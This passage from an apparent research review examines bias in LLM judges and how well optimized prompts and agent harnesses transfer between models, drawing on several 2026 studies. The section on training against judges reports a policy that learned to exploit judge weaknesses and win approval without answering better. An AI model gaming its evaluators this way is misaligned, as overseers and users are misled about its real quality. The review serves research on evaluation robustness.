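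If a component has learned one family's style, a judge from another family should reveal it. A preference that judges from different families share is harder to detect, and a preference for length may be one. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after adjusting for which model wrote it. Some of that improvement could be deserved, because longer answers may contain more useful information. But a developer who made answers longer would probably win approval from judges in several families before anyone had shown that the answers were better.

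### Training a model until judges approve

The studies so far measured bias in answers that had not been tuned to raise a judge's score. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so it can exploit weaknesses in the judge that ordinary answers rarely expose. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against one set of judges and tested them with others.

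The researchers used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its 0-to-9 scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first. The researchers then used each smaller judge to train policies by reinforcement learning and had the reference judge score the results.

Most policies trained with the direct judges eventually scored close to the maximum with their training judge, but their scores from the reference judge rose for a while and then fell. Here, scoring with a second judge exposed a gain that was specific to the first.

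With the reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores kept rising too. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had learned to exploit weaknesses in the judges rather than to answer requests better. The three premises therefore wrongly imply that this policy had improved. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to guard against such exploits did not work.

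The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different requests, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The policy won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons, which put it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. GPT-4.1 was the third judge to rate the policy highly, after the one used in training and the reference judge.

These judges were not fully independent of one another. The training judge had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning, and both the reference judge and GPT-4.1 came from OpenAI. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that written reasoning, the resulting policies did not win lasting approval from the reference judge. The weakness may have passed from one judge to another through training data. The experiment doesn't show whether a judge with no connection to OpenAI would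 also have approved. The policies based on Qwen models also did worse on Arena-Hard, so this outcome is not inevitable.

Liu and colleagues used a reference judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, and found that training judges that also reasoned did better. In the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the reference judge gave its verdict directly, and the training judges that did better were the ones that worked the same way. The experiments differ in many other ways, but we would expect these results if part of the measured improvement reflected a preference shared by the training judge and the reference judge.

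### A gain that held with another developer's judge

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging case in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. Their agent searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. They tuned its two prompts automatically, using scores for whether each report reached the correct answer and whether its citations supported its claims. The agent, the model that rewrote its prompts and the models that judged its reports all came from OpenAI, so the new prompts might simply have suited OpenAI judges.

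On 500 tasks about topics not used in the tuning, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The researchers then rescored 12 tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The gain was 0.129 with Claude as the judge and 0.069 with the original judges. If the tuning had mainly fitted the prompts to what OpenAI's models score highly, the gain should have been smaller with Claude.

Twelve tasks are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the gain of 0.129. Across the full 500 tasks, the change in score had a standard deviation of about 0.32. If Claude's scores varied as much, the average change over 12 tasks would have a standard error of about 0.09, and the true gain could plausibly be zero or twice the measured gain.

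Other parts of the experiment are more convincing. One part of the score measures whether a cited page exists in the collection, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. On 200 of the held-out tasks, that part rose from 82.7% to 91.3%. The share of reports that passed the check for a correct answer rose less, from 89.5% to 92.5%. A model made that check only when simpler text matching had failed.

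One of the researchers also labelled a sample of citations without seeing the judges' verdicts. On factual support, the original judge and Claude each agreed with these labels 80% of the time. On relevance, Claude agreed 91% of the time and the original judge 78%, because the original judge was too strict. The sample had fewer than 50 citations and a single annotator, but it allows the judges' scores to be checked against human judgment.

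The two studies also differed greatly in how heavily they optimized against their judges. Lumer and colleagues ran the agent 240 times and changed only its instructions, whereas Liu and colleagues changed a policy's weights over up to 1,200 training steps, each with many outputs. In addition, a wrong answer reduced the agent's score to zero, however good the citations looked, so there was less to gain from winning the judge's approval.

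### What a second model adds, and what it cannot

The combination of a second model and an independent measure separates explanations that either would leave open. Suppose that tuning has raised the source model's score:

| Second model's approval | Independent measure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | The component learned the source model's own preferences |
| Rises | No change | It learned a preference that both models share |
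| Rises | Rises | It became more useful, though approval may overstate by how much |
| No change | Rises | It became more useful in a way the second model doesn't reward |

A second model on its own can't distinguish between the cases in the middle two rows. Its judgment is most informative when it disapproves, as the reference judge eventually did of the policies trained against direct judges. Its approval is stronger evidence of quality if the second model comes from another developer and did not learn from the first model's outputs. More judges from the same family add little because they tend to share a bias.

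Disapproval can also result from a change in the judging method. *DramaGrow* (Zhang and Su, 2026) compared judges of machine-written drama scripts with a panel of five people. One model, GLM-5.2, matched the panel's preference about 55% of the time when it scored each script separately, and 85% of the time when it saw both scripts and had to choose. Part of the difference arose because close scores counted as ties, and ties counted as mistakes. An operator testing a replacement judge should therefore keep the instructions and scoring method the same, because otherwise a lower score may have nothing to do with the component.

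The drama study also suggests one way to measure quality independently when there is no single correct answer. Zhang and Su planted errors that contradicted the script's own plot and tested whether judges found them. For matters of taste, they used the panel's verdict only when at least four of the five people agreed, which happened on 114 of 135 pairs in the main test. They kept the other 21 pairs separate. A judge that disagrees with the majority on one of those pairs has not necessarily made a mistake.

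The strength of the evidence for the shared-usefulness view therefore depends on the measure. The overlap in attention that Yu and colleagues found between Flan-T5 models is little better than approval by a model from the same family. The exam scores they reported and the correct answers that Wu and colleagues counted are much stronger evidence. Mistral's higher win rate in Mutual-Taught is evidence of intermediate strength. The judge, GPT-4, came from a different developer than the reward model, but correcting for length removes only one of the preferences that the two might share.

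A second model is still needed when quality is measured independently, because a retriever that raises model A's accuracy may only be filling gaps in A's knowledge. Measuring model B's accuracy as well shows whether the retrieved passages are useful beyond A, which A's accuracy and B's approval can't show.

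## Do optimized prompts keep their gains on another model?

Prompts are easy to tune and to move between models, so researchers can tune one on each of several models and then test every prompt on every model. Most of these studies also count correct answers, which avoids the problems with judges. They should show how much of a tuned component's gain depends on the model it was tuned on, but their results vary widely. Depending on the task and the models, a prompt tuned on another model can keep all of its gain or perform worse than the untuned prompt.

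### How an optimizer revises a prompt

Most prompt optimizers repeat a simple loop. They run the current prompt on some training questions, score the answers, have a language model rewrite the prompt in light of the errors, and keep the new version if it scores higher. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, describe a version called GRACE. In their main experiments, DeepSeek-V3 answers the questions and a second model, DeepSeek-R1, revises the prompt. At each step, R1 sees three questions that V3 got right and three that it got wrong, and writes a candidate prompt meant to fix the errors without spoiling the successes. If P is the current prompt, P′ the candidate and f(P) the answering model's score with prompt P on a separate set of validation questions, the next prompt is

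P_next = P′ if f(P′) > f(P), and P otherwise

After five rejections in a row, R1 condenses the prompt by merging repeated rules and generalizing narrow ones. The loop runs for up to 80 steps.

The answering model's errors determine which corrections the optimizer proposes, and its scores determine which of them stay in the prompt. The optimizer will therefore keep a rule that only this model needs, but it is unlikely to add a rule against a mistake this model never makes, even if other models need that rule.

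Some optimizers rewrite the instructions, some add worked examples, and some do both. Several of the studies below use GEPA, which revises prompts using written feedback on errors. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts that each do best on some of the questions, rather than only the prompt with the best average score.

### How much carries over

Lesort and colleagues took the best chess prompt they had found for each of seven models and tried it on the seven other models in their study. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in 2. Many of the changes were tiny. The prompt tuned on Jev 1.13 raised every other model's accuracy, but in one case by only 0.18 percentage points, or one puzzle in 559.

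The size of a meaningful change depends on the target model. Over three runs with the original prompt, the standard deviation was 0.18 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.49 for Muse Spark 1.2. Four of the eight models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8 27B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Jev) made statistically significant gains with a borrowed prompt. But with 49 pairs, we would expect two or three to pass such a test by chance. The researchers also tested only for gains, so we can't tell from the test which of the 16 losses are real. They chose each prompt by its score on the same 559 puzzles, so the prompts might do less well on new ones.

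In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found worse transfer with eleven models from four families. They used GEPA to tune a prompt on each model for the third round of ANLI, a test in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Across the 110 pairs of different models, a prompt tuned on one model lowered the other's accuracy by an average of 1.4 points.

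A loss of that size would mean little for any one pair. Prompts optimized for another model changed about 10% of a model's answers, or 38 out of 400. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, chance alone would typically move accuracy up or down by as much as 1.5 points. The average over 110 pairs is more reliable, although it comes from only eleven prompts and the same 400 questions. GEPA ran for only 20 steps of 20 questions each, so some prompts may have helped even their own models too little to have any gain to transfer.

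The GRACE experiments are easier to interpret because Shi and colleagues tuned prompts on both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 for the same five reasoning tasks. This table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy, with retention calculated from it:

| Task | Untuned prompt | Tuned on DeepSeek-V3 | Tuned on GPT-4.1 | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming geometric shapes | 43.0 | 52.0 | 94.5 | 17% |
| Finding translation errors | 72.9 | 80.7 | 85.0 | 65% |
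| Detecting sarcasm | 93.7 | 93.7 | 95.8 | 0% |
| Recommending films | 75.0 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 77% |
| Reasoning about beliefs | 87.0 | 82.5 | 96.5 | −47% |
| Average | 74.3 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 30% |

The film result and the gap between the two tuned prompts on shapes are both well beyond sampling error. The loss on beliefs is 18 questions out of 400, which is suggestive but could be chance. Retention may also be slightly understated, because the researchers tested several of the top prompts for each model and reported the best test result, which favours a model's own prompts.

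The prompts optimized on DeepSeek also raised Llama-3.3-70B's average from 77.9% to 85.2%, with about two-thirds of the gain coming from the film task. Prompts from another optimizer, PromptAgent, kept 16% of their gain on GPT-4.1, a smaller share than GRACE's prompts kept. GRACE condenses its prompts, which may make them more portable, but they were also already better than PromptAgent's on DeepSeek.

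Retention was much higher in *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), which had a different goal. Its method, SEPO, searches for ten system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. Each prompt must make the model's answers to open-ended requests differ from its usual answers and from its answers under the other nine prompts, while staying above a minimum quality. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to judge how varied and how novel the answers were.

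On Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, prompts optimized on another model kept 84–112% of the gains in diversity and novelty that prompts optimized on the model itself produced. On Qwen3-1.7B, they kept only 64–67% of the diversity gain and 79–83% of the novelty gain. The shortfall in diversity, about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, is larger than the choice of test requests could explain. But Chen and colleagues ran only one search on each source model, so a second search might have produced better or worse prompts.

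Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, tuned prompts for models that answer questions about images. In their method, CMVF, a second model looks at the images behind wrong answers and describes the relevant details without seeing the correct answer. It then turns recurring oversights into instructions. These are Qwen3.5-4B's average scores on eight tests:

| Method | Tuned on | Accuracy |
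|---|---|---|
| CMVF | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.5 |
| CMVF | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 72.1 |
| CMVF | Phi-3.5-vision | 73.1 |
| CMVF | Qwen3.5-4B | 75.0 |
| TextGrad | Qwen3.5-4B | 70.3 |
| DSPy | Qwen3.5-4B | 72.0 |

All three borrowed prompts scored higher than the one TextGrad tuned on the target model. Without the untuned prompt's score, it is unclear how much of their gain they kept, because a better method can lose a lot in transfer and still score higher. Against DSPy, a stronger method than TextGrad, one borrowed prompt scored lower and another scored 0.1 points higher.

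The spread that Liu and colleagues report for each test suggests that the average for one CMVF run has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, if the tests vary independently. The target's own prompt has a convincing 3.5-point lead over the worst borrowed prompt, but its 1.9-point lead over the best is less convincing. The prompt borrowed from Phi is clearly better than TextGrad, by 2.8 points, but the 1.2-point lead of the prompt from Qwen2.5-VL is too small to be clear.

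### Room to improve

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how much each target model could improve. GPT-4.1 already detected sarcasm correctly 93.7% of the time. Its own tuned prompt corrected only two more answers out of 95, so the 0% retention on this task is almost no evidence about transfer.

Prompts can also transfer poorly when the new model has a lot of room to improve. GPT-4.1 had the most room on geometric shapes, where the prompt tuned on it added 51.5 points and the prompt tuned on another model added 9. This task supplied more than half of the total gain from tuning on GPT-4.1. Without it, average retention would be 45% instead of 30%, so an average across tasks can depend heavily on which tasks are included.

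Results from the simpler prompts that Shi and colleagues tested suggest why so little carried over on shapes. The two models needed different kinds of help:

| Prompt for the shapes task | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 65.5 | 43.0 |
| With a request to think step by step | 80.0 | 40.0 |
| With worked examples | 62.0 | 70.0 |

Of the two models, asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only DeepSeek, and adding worked examples helped only GPT-4.1. Tuning a prompt on DeepSeek would not have rewarded adding those examples. The problem on GPT-4.1 looks like a missing aid that DeepSeek's errors gave no reason to include, rather than a harmful instruction carried over from DeepSeek.

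### Task knowledge and corrections for one model

A prompt should transfer better if it explains the task than if it corrects one model's mistakes. The CMVF prompts mostly explain the task. For questions about charts, the prompt tuned on Qwen3.5-4B instructs the model to read the axis labels, units and legend before comparing values, which is good advice for any model. On that test, the target model scored between 80.5% and 84.3% with prompts tuned on other models, compared with 81.4% with its own.

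SEPO's prompts specify a way of answering, such as writing from the viewpoint of a different stakeholder. Retention may be high because a model only has to follow the instruction for its answers to change, and Chen and colleagues measured that change rather than whether the answers were correct. High retention is limited evidence that the prompts are useful, because they generally lowered the judge's quality scores. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, prompts optimized on another model raised diversity by 2.62 points but lowered quality by 0.45 points.

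The task itself may not explain the ANLI losses. There is little procedure to write down for deciding whether one statement follows from another, but a prompt can sometimes help. GRACE raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 89.3% to 100% on CB, a test with the same three possible answers as ANLI. CB has only 56 test questions, so the gain was six answers.

Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026), in *APO-DD*, come closest to testing the content of a prompt directly. Their task is to separate the overlapping conversations in a group chat. For each message, a model decides whether it starts a new conversation or continues an earlier one. They used GEPA to tune the prompt's instructions and chat layout on Qwen3.5-9B for four versions of the task. The versions differ in whether the model picks an earlier message or a whole conversation, and in whether it also sees later messages.

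With Qwen, tuning the layout improved results in all four versions, while tuning the instructions did not always help. The best layout listed each conversation's participants and marked later messages as context only. It averaged 68.7 across seven accuracy measures, compared with 57.5 for the best prompt refined by hand.

The pattern reversed when Takada and colleagues gave the same prompts to Gemma-4-12B. The tuned instructions beat the starting prompt in three of the four versions, and in the fourth, tuning had not changed the instructions. The tuned layouts mostly did worse than the starting layout. They did not tune prompts on Gemma, so retention is unknown, but where a score fell below the starting point, none of the gain survived.

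The best layout also worked well with Qwen on chats about other topics and on chats from Slack, a different platform. Its gains therefore carried over to new data but not to a new model, which is what we would expect from an idiosyncratic preference. This evidence is somewhat limited because the optimizer added some brief instructions to the layout and the researchers ran each optimization only once.

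Worked examples can suit one model and not another too. In the chess study, one optimizer, BootstrapFewShot, only adds examples, while GEPA's prompts there consist mainly of written guidance. The table shows the average change in accuracy when Lesort and colleagues tuned each model's prompt on that model itself:

| Model | Examples only | GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | +6.1 | +0.7 |
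| Qwen3.8 27B | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Jev 1.13 | +0.6 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.1 | +1.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | −3.0 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −8.5 | −0.2 |

The gain for Flash Lite and the loss for Luna are both several times larger than the run-to-run variation. Luna and Muse, the two models that lost the most accuracy, normally write more than a thousand tokens before they choose a move, while Flash Lite writes about 14. The examples may have led Luna and Muse to reason less or in a less useful way.

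These differences help explain why Flash Lite's tuned prompt made five of the other seven models worse in the transfer matrix. Flash Lite itself gained more from tuning than any other model, 7.6 points with its best optimizer, but examples made up about 78% of the text in its best prompts. A large gain on the source model can therefore be a sign that a prompt may transfer poorly, if the gain comes from help that other models don't need.

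Chlenski and colleagues also gave all eleven models the same ten new prompts and measured how each prompt shifted the models' relative confidence in the possible answers to each question. On average, one model's shifts explained only 9% of the variation in another's. This figure is uncertain for the six models that the researchers used through an online service, because the service often left out the probabilities of unlikely answers and the researchers had to fill in the missing values.

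The same prompt can still help several models by correcting different errors in each. The new prompts made the models' answers more alike, with one model's confidence explaining 48% of the variation in another's, up from 39%. Models that start from different positions must shift in different ways to move closer together.

### From weaker models to stronger ones

Prompts may also transfer better from small models to larger ones than the other way around. Lesort and colleagues cite an earlier finding that prompts tuned on small models help larger ones, while prompts tuned on large models harm smaller ones. They also cite a result from Agrawal and colleagues, who developed GEPA, that prompts tuned on a small model did better on a larger model than prompts other optimizers had tuned directly on it. Like CMVF's win over TextGrad, this result shows that some of the gain carried over, but not how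 much.

The chess results fit the pattern. Jev solved only 7.3% of the puzzles before tuning, fewer than any other model except GPT-4o Mini. Its tuned prompt was the only one that helped every other model. Flash Lite, whose prompt transferred badly, solved 26.3%.

However, Jev is also the only model that chooses from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, so it can't make an illegal move or format its answer wrongly. For the other models, such errors count as wrong answers, and a prompt can raise the score by preventing them. A prompt tuned on Jev could raise its score only by improving its choice of moves. That prompt may have transferred well because it helped models choose better moves, and not because Jev is weak.

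The image models show the same tendency. With their own CMVF prompts, Phi averaged 55.9%, LLaVA 58.7% and Qwen2.5-VL 60.1%. When Liu and colleagues moved these prompts to the much stronger Qwen3.5-4B, the order reversed, with Phi's prompt doing best and Qwen2.5-VL's worst, even though Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3.5-4B come from the same developer. With three source models and gaps of about a point, this could be chance.

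SEPO offers the best evidence on whether prompts transfer better from smaller models to larger ones or the reverse, because it compares transferred prompts with those optimized on the target model. Prompts from Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, were never significantly worse than a larger model's own. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, they were significantly better for both quality and novelty. In the other direction, Qwen3-1.7B lost about a third of the diversity gain when it used prompts from Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B. Size alone doesn't predict the gain, though. Prompts from Qwen3-1.7B raised diversity by 2.62 points on Qwen3-30B-A3B but by only 1.28 on Qwen3-32B.

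The asymmetry may arise because a weaker model makes most of a stronger model's mistakes and others besides. A prompt tuned on the weaker model would then address the stronger model's mistakes, while one tuned on the stronger model would leave many of the weaker model's mistakes uncorrected. This explanation doesn't fit well with Faisal and colleagues' finding that prompts borrowed from another model corrected shared errors less often than errors only the target model made, unless the shared errors were inherently harder to correct.

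A weak model may also be unable to follow a prompt tuned on a strong one. In the ANLI experiment, the prompt tuned on Llama 4 Maverick changed 46% of the answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, compared with an average of about 10% across all pairs of models. Researchers could separate the effect of a model's strength from that of its prompt's content by tuning instructions, examples and layout separately on a small and a large model from the same family, then testing each part on the other model.

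## Which parts of an agent harness survive a change of model?

Unlike a prompt, a harness can give a model a better editing tool or interrupt it when it has run the same command twenty times. Part of a harness is text, which may suit one model more than another, and part is ordinary code that runs the same way with any model. Studies that move a tuned harness to a new model therefore help show what a component must contain to remain useful. Their results so far conflict. Some harnesses improved every model tested, while others did nothing for the new model or made it worse.

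### How failed runs become harness edits

Researchers use the term *harness evolution* for the automatic tuning of a harness. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, AHE, that starts with a short prompt and one tool, a shell for running commands. It can then edit seven kinds of part: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware, skills, sub-agents and long-term memory. Middleware is code that runs between the model's steps, such as a check when the model tries to finish. Skills are instruction files for particular kinds of work, and sub-agents are other agents that the main agent can call.

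In each round, the agent attempts every task at least twice. A second agent reads the records and reports why runs failed. A third edits the harness and predicts which failing tasks each edit will fix and which passing tasks it may break. After the next round, the system compares these predictions with the results and reverts edits that did not work. About 34% of the predicted fixes came true, five times the rate for random guesses, but only 12% of the predicted breakages did, about twice the random rate.

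As in prompt optimization, the source model's failures determine what goes into the harness, but here the editor can also respond with code. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates "capability" patches, which change code, from "steering" patches, which change text such as prompts and reminders. The system tests each patch on the batch of tasks that prompted it and, if the patch helps, on separate development tasks. The two kinds of patch fixed failures at similar rates (55% and 58%), but capability patches broke working tasks about half as often (8% compared with 17%). These rates were measured on the source model, so they don't show that code transfers better to a new one.

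### Harnesses that helped other models

Lin and colleagues ran AHE for ten rounds on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, which an agent carries out by typing commands. The source model was GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting. They then gave the finished harness, unchanged, to models from three other developers:

| Model | Starting harness | AHE harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning (source) | 69.7 | 77.0 | 7.3 |
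| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.7 | 61.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 56.2 | 62.5 | 6.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 36.5 | 41.6 | 5.1 |

The three new models gained an average of 7.2 points, almost exactly as much as the source model.

*HARNESS COMPASS* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) also used GPT-5.4 as the source model, with extended reasoning turned off, and took its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in Python projects. The evolved harness raised the share of tasks solved from 51.8% to 61.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 70.0% to 73.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet gained less partly because it had fewer failures to correct, but the harness also removed a smaller share of them, a net 13% compared with 19% for GPT-5.4.

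AutoSaddler's harness for GAIA2, a set of assistant tasks on a simulated smartphone, was tuned to Claude Opus 4.6 and raised that model's score from 53.0% to 62.0%. When Park and colleagues replaced Opus with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the harness still raised Haiku's score by 5.6 points.

None of these studies evolved a harness on the replacement model, so retention is unknown in all three. The first two also used a baseline that is easy to beat, an untuned harness that is little more than a shell. A well-designed general harness might have helped the new models as much as the evolved one did. On GPT-5.4, OpenAI's Codex harness scored 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2, which is 2.2 points higher than the harness AHE started from. Lin and colleagues did not report how the other models performed with a ready-made harness.

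### Harnesses that stopped helping

The largest set of transfers, reported in *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. *VERSE* presents a method that lets a harness optimizer test draft edits before submitting them, and adds it to four existing optimizers, including a version of AHE. The transfer test ran ten harnesses unchanged on Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2. These harnesses had been evolved on a small model for SWE-rebench, another set of software repair tasks.

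The average benefit across the ten harnesses was close to zero. With DeepSeek, eight of the ten lowered accuracy, and the average change was −1.6 points. But the harnesses had gained only about one to five points on the source model, or roughly one to five of the 108 test tasks, so there was little gain to lose. The result is good evidence against a large general benefit, but weaker evidence about how much of a real gain is lost when the model is replaced.

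Much larger gains were at stake in an experiment by Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Building*. Their method builds a separate harness for each model to repair security flaws in software. A patch succeeds if the program still builds and an input that used to trigger the flaw no longer does. The table shows changes on the 200 flaws in SEC-bench, compared with each model's untuned harness:

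| Model using the harness | Harness built for | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-31B | +32.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | +24.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B | +32.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | −12.2 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | Gemma-4-31B | −3.0 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.0 |

The same harness retained 76% of the available gain (24.5/32.2) on Gemma-4-31B but lowered performance on GPT-OSS-120B, where retention was −38%.

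These ratios probably mix the effect of changing the model with the effect of using a weaker optimizer. Claude Opus 5.5 built the models' own harnesses, but the only harness that Lbath and colleagues report for Muse-Glimmer is one it built itself. When Muse-Glimmer built a harness for Gemma, Gemma gained 26.7 points. Gemma kept 92% of that gain with the borrowed harness, so most of its apparent loss could come from the weaker optimizer rather than the change of model. A harness that Muse-Glimmer built for GPT-OSS added only 3.8 points, which is too small for a useful ratio but still 16 points better than the borrowed harness.

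Muse-Glimmer solved 87.5% of the tasks both with and without its own harness. Lbath and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the benchmark's ceiling. A harness's gain on the source model can therefore be a poor predictor of how much it will help the next model.

### Repairs and breakages

A harness can harm a strong model even if nothing in it is particular to the source model. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, give a formula for the net change:

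Δ = (1 − p)r − pq

Here p is the share of tasks the model solves with the original harness, r is the share of its failures that the new harness repairs, and q is the share of its successes that the new harness spoils. Suppose r is 20% and q is 10%. A model that starts at 40% gains 12 points and loses 4, for a net gain of 8. A model that starts at 80% gains 4 points and loses 8, for a net loss of 4. The new harness helps only if q is less than r(1 − p)/p, and that limit falls as the model improves.

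This could explain some of the pattern in the positive studies, where Sonnet gained less than GPT-5.4, but not all of it, because Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite was the weakest of AHE's three new models and gained the least. It also can't explain the results with the Muse-Glimmer harness. Without the harness tuning, Gemma's success rate was in the low-to-mid 40s and GPT-OSS's was about 60%. From those starting points, no single pair of values for r and q gives both Gemma's gain of 24.5 points and GPT-OSS's loss of 12.2. The harness must have repaired a larger share of Gemma's failures, spoiled a larger share of GPT-OSS's successes, or both.

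### Common errors and one model's habits

To explain such differences, Wang and colleagues propose that parts of a harness that fix errors common to many models should transfer, while parts that correct one model's habits should not. They base this on the one clear success among their ten harnesses. That harness, produced by an optimizer called HarnessX with VERSE's testing tools added, raised Qwen3-Coder's score from 13.9% to 21.0%.

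That harness has a very short prompt and a code file with three functions. It provides a tool for editing files, sends increasingly insistent reminders if the agent has not edited a source file or run the tests by a certain turn, and fixes two common problems with the computing environment. The researchers compared Qwen's runs on all 108 tasks with and without the harness to find out what had helped.

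Without the new harness, Qwen never used an editing tool. It wrote every change as a block of text inside a shell command, where a misplaced quotation mark can stop the whole command from working. With the harness, Qwen used the editing tool in all 108 runs, and eight tasks changed from failure to success. In all eight of the original runs, quoting errors had kept the change from reaching the file, and with the harness the changes reached it. Eight tasks out of 108 is 7.4 points, so the editing problem is large enough to account for the whole gain of 7.1 points.

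In the full version of VERSE, the optimizer also revises its own methods. The harness it produced contained corrections for the small model's behaviour. With Qwen, that harness scored 12.7%, slightly below the untuned harness.

Other results in the study fit this explanation. On Terminal-Bench, the agent runs a single command each turn, and its edits don't depend on shell quotation marks, which left the harness no such error to fix. None of the harnesses evolved for that benchmark produced a similar jump on a new model. DeepSeek gained only 0.9 points from the harness that helped Qwen so much, which would make sense if DeepSeek already handled edits well. Wang and colleagues describe Qwen as the weaker of the two at basic tool use.

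Still, this explanation covers one harness on one model and was worked out after the result was known. The researchers did not remove the reminders or the environment fixes to see whether the editing tool was enough by itself. DeepSeek's small gain also suggests that "common to many models" may be too strong. The harness's benefit depended on the replacement model making an error that the harness could fix, and an operator can't assume that without looking at the new model's runs.

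Better evidence that editing errors are common comes from Lbath and colleagues, whose optimizer diagnosed each model's failures separately. Three of their models had trouble changing files through the shell, as Qwen did:

| Model | How its edits failed | Editing tool in the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Tabs and spaces didn't match the file | Replaces an exact block of lines |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Multi-line commands matched nothing, with no warning | Replaces a numbered range of lines |
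| GPT-OSS-120B | Multi-line commands corrupted the file | Applies a patch |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Quoting errors stopped the command | Replaces one piece of text with another |

(The last row is from Wang and colleagues, and its tool is the borrowed one.)

The models share the error, but the optimizer chose a different remedy each time. Lbath and colleagues say the patch tool gave GPT-OSS the interface it expected, so a model may already be used to one way of editing before anyone tunes a harness for it. A harness with a different editing tool could then fix a shared error and still suit the model badly. This might explain why the Muse-Glimmer harness harmed GPT-OSS, which they did not examine. They could test this explanation by replacing only the editing tool.

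Other failures were plainly specific to one model. With the untuned harness, Gemma-4-31B hit a step or time limit before submitting a patch in 45% of its attempts, mostly because it kept repeating a command. In one case it printed the same few lines of code 133 times in a row and never edited a file. The harness tuned for Gemma interrupts the model after three repeated commands, lets it restart with a note to itself, and requires it to write down its current hypothesis before each command. With this harness, unfinished attempts fell to 0.5%.

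The smaller Gemma-4-E4B had the opposite problem. It stopped after a median of 16 steps, usually with a wrong patch or none. Its harness has a tool that rebuilds the program and reruns the triggering input, and its instructions forbid the model to finish until that tool reports success. Lbath and colleagues removed the guard against repetition from this harness, and results did not measurably change. This is the most direct evidence that a fix for one model's habit can be useless to another, even one from the same developer and generation.

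Lin and colleagues added one part of the AHE harness at a time to the starting harness. Memory alone raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.6 points, tools by 3.3 and middleware by 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. They draw a conclusion close to the claim that code transfers between models and text does not, which would let an operator keep the tools and rewrite the prompts. But they ran this test only on GPT-5.4, the source model, so it can't show which parts helped DeepSeek or Qwen. Memory, which raised the score most, is also text. It consists of 12 lessons about cases that are easy to get wrong, such as leaving a margin when a task sets a performance target.

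Text mattered even more in the harness for Gemma-4-E4B. Restoring the original instructions erased 35.5 points of its 36.1-point gain, and removing all three tools erased 30.4 points. These losses add up to more than the gain because the parts depend on one another. For example, the instruction to finish only after a successful check is of little use to a model that can't reliably edit the file. An operator who carries over the tools but not the instructions for using them could lose most of the benefit of both.

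### Limits fitted to the source model

A harness also contains numbers, such as how many steps an agent may take, and these can suit one model without anyone intending it. Lin and colleagues report that evolution fitted AHE's step budget and time limit to GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting. They tested the same model at the settings on either side:

| GPT-5.4 reasoning setting | Gain from the AHE harness (points) |
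|---|---|
| Medium | 2.3 |
| High (source) | 7.3 |
| Extra high | 2.3 |

At the highest setting, the model spends longer on each step, so more attempts run out of time and count as failures on the benchmark. At the medium setting, the model has time to spare but reasons less well. Changing the setting can therefore lose part of a gain even when the weights are the same and every tool and instruction still makes sense.

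The peak in the middle may be partly an artefact of selection. AHE keeps the harness from the round that scored highest on the same 89 tasks at the high setting. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result at that setting but not at the other two. The difference between 2.3 and 7.3 points is also only four or five tasks.

The other harnesses contain similar numbers. The one that helped Qwen sends reminders at fixed turn counts. Gemma-4-31B's instructions tell it to state the cause of the flaw and its planned fix within about 15 commands, which is sensible for a model that otherwise runs for a median of 102 steps. Gemma-4-E4B normally stopped after 16 steps, so it would reach that deadline just before stopping. Limits like these are easy to change, so an operator should check them before concluding that the rest of the harness doesn't suit the new model.

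### Fitted to the model or to the benchmark

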